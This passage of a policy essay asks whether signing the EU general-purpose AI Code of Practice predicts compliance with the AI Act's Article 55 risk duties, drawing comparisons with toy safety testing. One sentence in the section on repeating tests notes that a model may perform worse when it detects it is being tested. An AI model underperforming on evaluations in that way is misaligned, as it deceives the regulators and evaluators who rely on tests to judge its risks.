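Prović, who works at the AI Office, explains that legislators kept the Act broad because specific rules could have been obsolete before they applied. That was a reason to prescribe a process instead. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend this kind of regulation, which makes companies manage their own risks under supervision. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), from the Society for Risk Analysis, summarises their argument that AI is too varied for fixed rules. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that the Act's detailed processes tend to turn compliance into a "tick-box activity". A process can deal with a danger that nobody foresaw, but an inspector can much more easily check that a company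 carried out an assessment than judge whether the assessment was any good.

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is the closest earlier case because it also prescribes a process. But researchers could judge certified plants by a separate outcome, their violations of clean-air law. For AI developers, the voluntary code and the binding duty both mostly concern process, and there is no separate record of outcomes to judge developers by.

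The threshold also depends on what competitors do, whereas a toy maker's duties don't change when a competitor sells a worse toy. The code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront beyond that. Its security commitment goes further, requiring signatories to protect a model against theft unless a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. If one company publishes its model's weights, another may therefore no longer have to protect a weaker model.

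Outsiders can repeat some tests of AI models. The code asks for reproducible results and requires independent evaluators in most cases, though a company can proceed without them if it searches and finds nobody qualified. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, either to judge compliance when the company's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can also demand access to the source code. Even a repeated test can mislead if the model performs worse when it detects that it is being tested. Toy laboratories do not face this problem, which the code tells signatories to minimise.

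A laboratory can find that a rattle is a choking hazard before any child has choked on it. Systemic risks from AI models, by contrast, may involve disasters that are unlikely in any given year. If a developer's poor safeguards created a 2% chance of disaster each year, the developer would still have a 94% chance of getting through three years without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence of good safeguards. When something goes wrong, the developer usually holds the evidence and writes the analysis of the causes. Lawsuits may not make up for this because, as Kaminski and Selbst note, the Act gives injured people no right to sue.

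A model can also become more dangerous without a change to its weights, for instance when users connect it to new tools or give it more computing power. Signatories must update their risk reports when this happens, so a developer that complied at release may be in breach six months later even if it hasn't changed the model.

The Commission has the advantage of supervising few companies. Even with 15 developers, its 36-person unit for the most advanced models would have more than two officials for each, which is probably far more attention than most toy makers get. But each case is much harder, and the code's drafters had recommended 100 staff for the office's safety unit. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

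### Recalling a model with published weights

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and makes no exception for published weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off access. If it has published the weights, it can take down its download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't delete the copies people have already made. Toy recalls are incomplete too, but people can't duplicate an unreturned toy the way they can duplicate downloaded weights.

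The code partly recognises this. Its security commitment ends once a company publishes the weights, since there is no longer anything to steal. It also suggests holding the weights back at first as a possible safety measure. For models with published weights, safety depends almost entirely on the assessment before release. A developer that signs the code but publishes too early can still keep its promise by cooperating fully with a recall, but this will achieve little.

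### A rattle and a model

A toy maker and an AI developer may both say they comply. The toy maker's claim can be tested with a small-parts cylinder, which is the same for every manufacturer, so a second laboratory should nearly always get the same result. The laboratories might disagree about whether a rattle is meant for children under three, but that dispute would be narrow.

The developer has to assess, among other things, whether its model could enable large cyberattacks. Suppose the model breaks into six of 20 simulated company networks in testing, or 30%. The code requires a measurable risk tier and a safety margin, but gives a number for neither. The developer has set its tier at 50% of networks with a margin of 10 percentage points, so it accepts anything below 40% and releases the model. A second developer with an identical model and the same margin has set its tier at 35%. Its limit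 is 25%, so it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Both developers have done what the code describes, but they have reached opposite decisions on the same evidence.

An outside evaluator then gives the first developer's model more time and better tools, and the model breaks into nine networks, or 45%, which is over the developer's own limit. The developer replies that few criminals have such resources, and the evaluator answers that many soon will. Under the code, tests should match the abilities of the attackers in a risk scenario that the developer itself writes.

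The developer can also argue that the risk is acceptable even at 45%, because the model refuses most harmful requests and company staff monitor the rest. That depends on how well those safeguards hold up against determined users, which is another judgement. Two competent and honest officials could therefore disagree about whether the company has broken Article 55.

A Commission decision would officially settle whether a developer has complied, unless a court overturned it, but no such decisions exist yet. People need to agree on which developers have complied before they can find out whether signatories comply more often than other developers.

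### What disputed verdicts do to a comparison

Unreliable verdicts make a real difference between signatories and others look smaller. Suppose, as in the invented example at the start, that 80% of signatories and 60% of other companies comply. If assessors reach the right verdict with probability *a* for every company, the gap on record will be

recorded gap = true gap × (2*a* − 1).

| | Toy-like test | Disputed judgement |
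|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 95% | 70% |
| Signatories recorded as compliant | 77% | 62% |
| Others recorded as compliant | 59% | 54% |
| Recorded gap | 18 points | 8 points |
| Companies needed in each group | About 100 | About 600 |

The last row shows how many companies a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A group of 5 to 15 providers would be far too small even if every verdict were correct, so researchers won't be able to determine from statistics alone whether signing predicts compliance with Article 55.

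The formula also assumes that assessors are equally likely to be wrong about signatories and non-signatories, which is doubtful. A toy laboratory doesn't need to know what the manufacturer has signed, but the AI Office does, because it judges signatories against the code and other providers against their own methods. If officials find the code's familiar format easier to accept, signatories will look more compliant even if their models are no safer. Part of the link between signing and compliance would then come from how the office measures compliance.

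### Why signing might predict better for AI

The EU code matches the corresponding law much more closely than the marketplaces' pledge did, because the code's safety chapter covers the whole duty to manage risk, from identifying a risk to deciding whether to release the model. A company that follows the chapter well has probably done most of what Article 55 requires.

Signatories also have a better idea of what the regulator wants. Prović points out that the code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, which is more useful when the law is vague. A toy maker can read the legal test in a published standard whether or not it has signed anything, but a developer facing a duty to "assess and mitigate" needs guidance. Non-signatories can read the code too, but they don't get the same regular contact with the AI Office. A signatory that submits its framework and risk reports and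 sits on the taskforce has several chances each year to hear that something is inadequate before it becomes a case.

The industry was also already familiar with much of what the code asks for. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

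But that finding supports prediction more than causation, and it doesn't clearly separate signatories from other companies. The researchers reviewed Meta's documents along with those of other companies, and Meta later declined to sign the code. They also stress that their comparison of documents doesn't indicate legal compliance.

### Why it might predict worse

The AI Office knows about much of a signatory's conduct only from what the signatory reports. According to Uuk, the November 2026 open letter on self-declared compliance, led by The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in evaluations. Without that capacity, regular meetings may mostly show which companies write good reports. Authorities also rely on toy makers' declarations, but they can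 check them by buying and testing the toys.

A developer that still uses the tests it had when it signed may also no longer be keeping its promise, because signatories committed to a state-of-the-art framework and state-of-the-art tests. The risks change as well. The open letter argued that the newest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities during 2026, after most signatories had made their commitments. Product standards change too, but every manufacturer can read what is different in the new edition. The code's drafters wanted a regular review, for instance every two years, but AI changes a lot in that time.

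Kaminski and Selbst warn that if a harmonised standard for these models turns out stricter than the code, companies might be able to keep following the code as the "path of least regulatory resistance". Staying a signatory would then be a sign that a company wanted the easier option. They also suggest that providers of generative AI may be unable to meet some of the Act's requirements. If they are right, signing can't predict compliance with those requirements, because none of these providers will comply.

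Competition could change a company's conduct after it signs a code. EU officials have warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Uuk. A developer may sincerely promise to delay any model whose risks are unacceptable, then find months later that a rival's release has made delay far more expensive. Because the developer also sets its own risk tiers, it may be able to relax them instead of openly breaking its promise. Toy makers also face competition, but they cannot change the size of the cylinder used to test toys for small parts.

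These arguments apply to different duties. Contact with the AI Office and familiarity with its forms should help signatories deliver complete reports on time, which officials can check fairly easily. The doubts about self-reporting and competition mostly concern whether a company's decisions about risk were sound. Signing could therefore predict on-time reporting well but safe releases poorly, and an overall compliance rate would hide the difference.

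The AI Office could test the second part by asking independent experts to run the same evaluations on signatories' and non-signatories' models, without telling the experts which companies had signed. It could then publish how often each company's own account of its model matched the results. Article 92 allows it to appoint such experts, at least when it is investigating systemic risks. Meta and any Chinese developers that the duties cover would have to give access on the same terms as OpenAI and Google.
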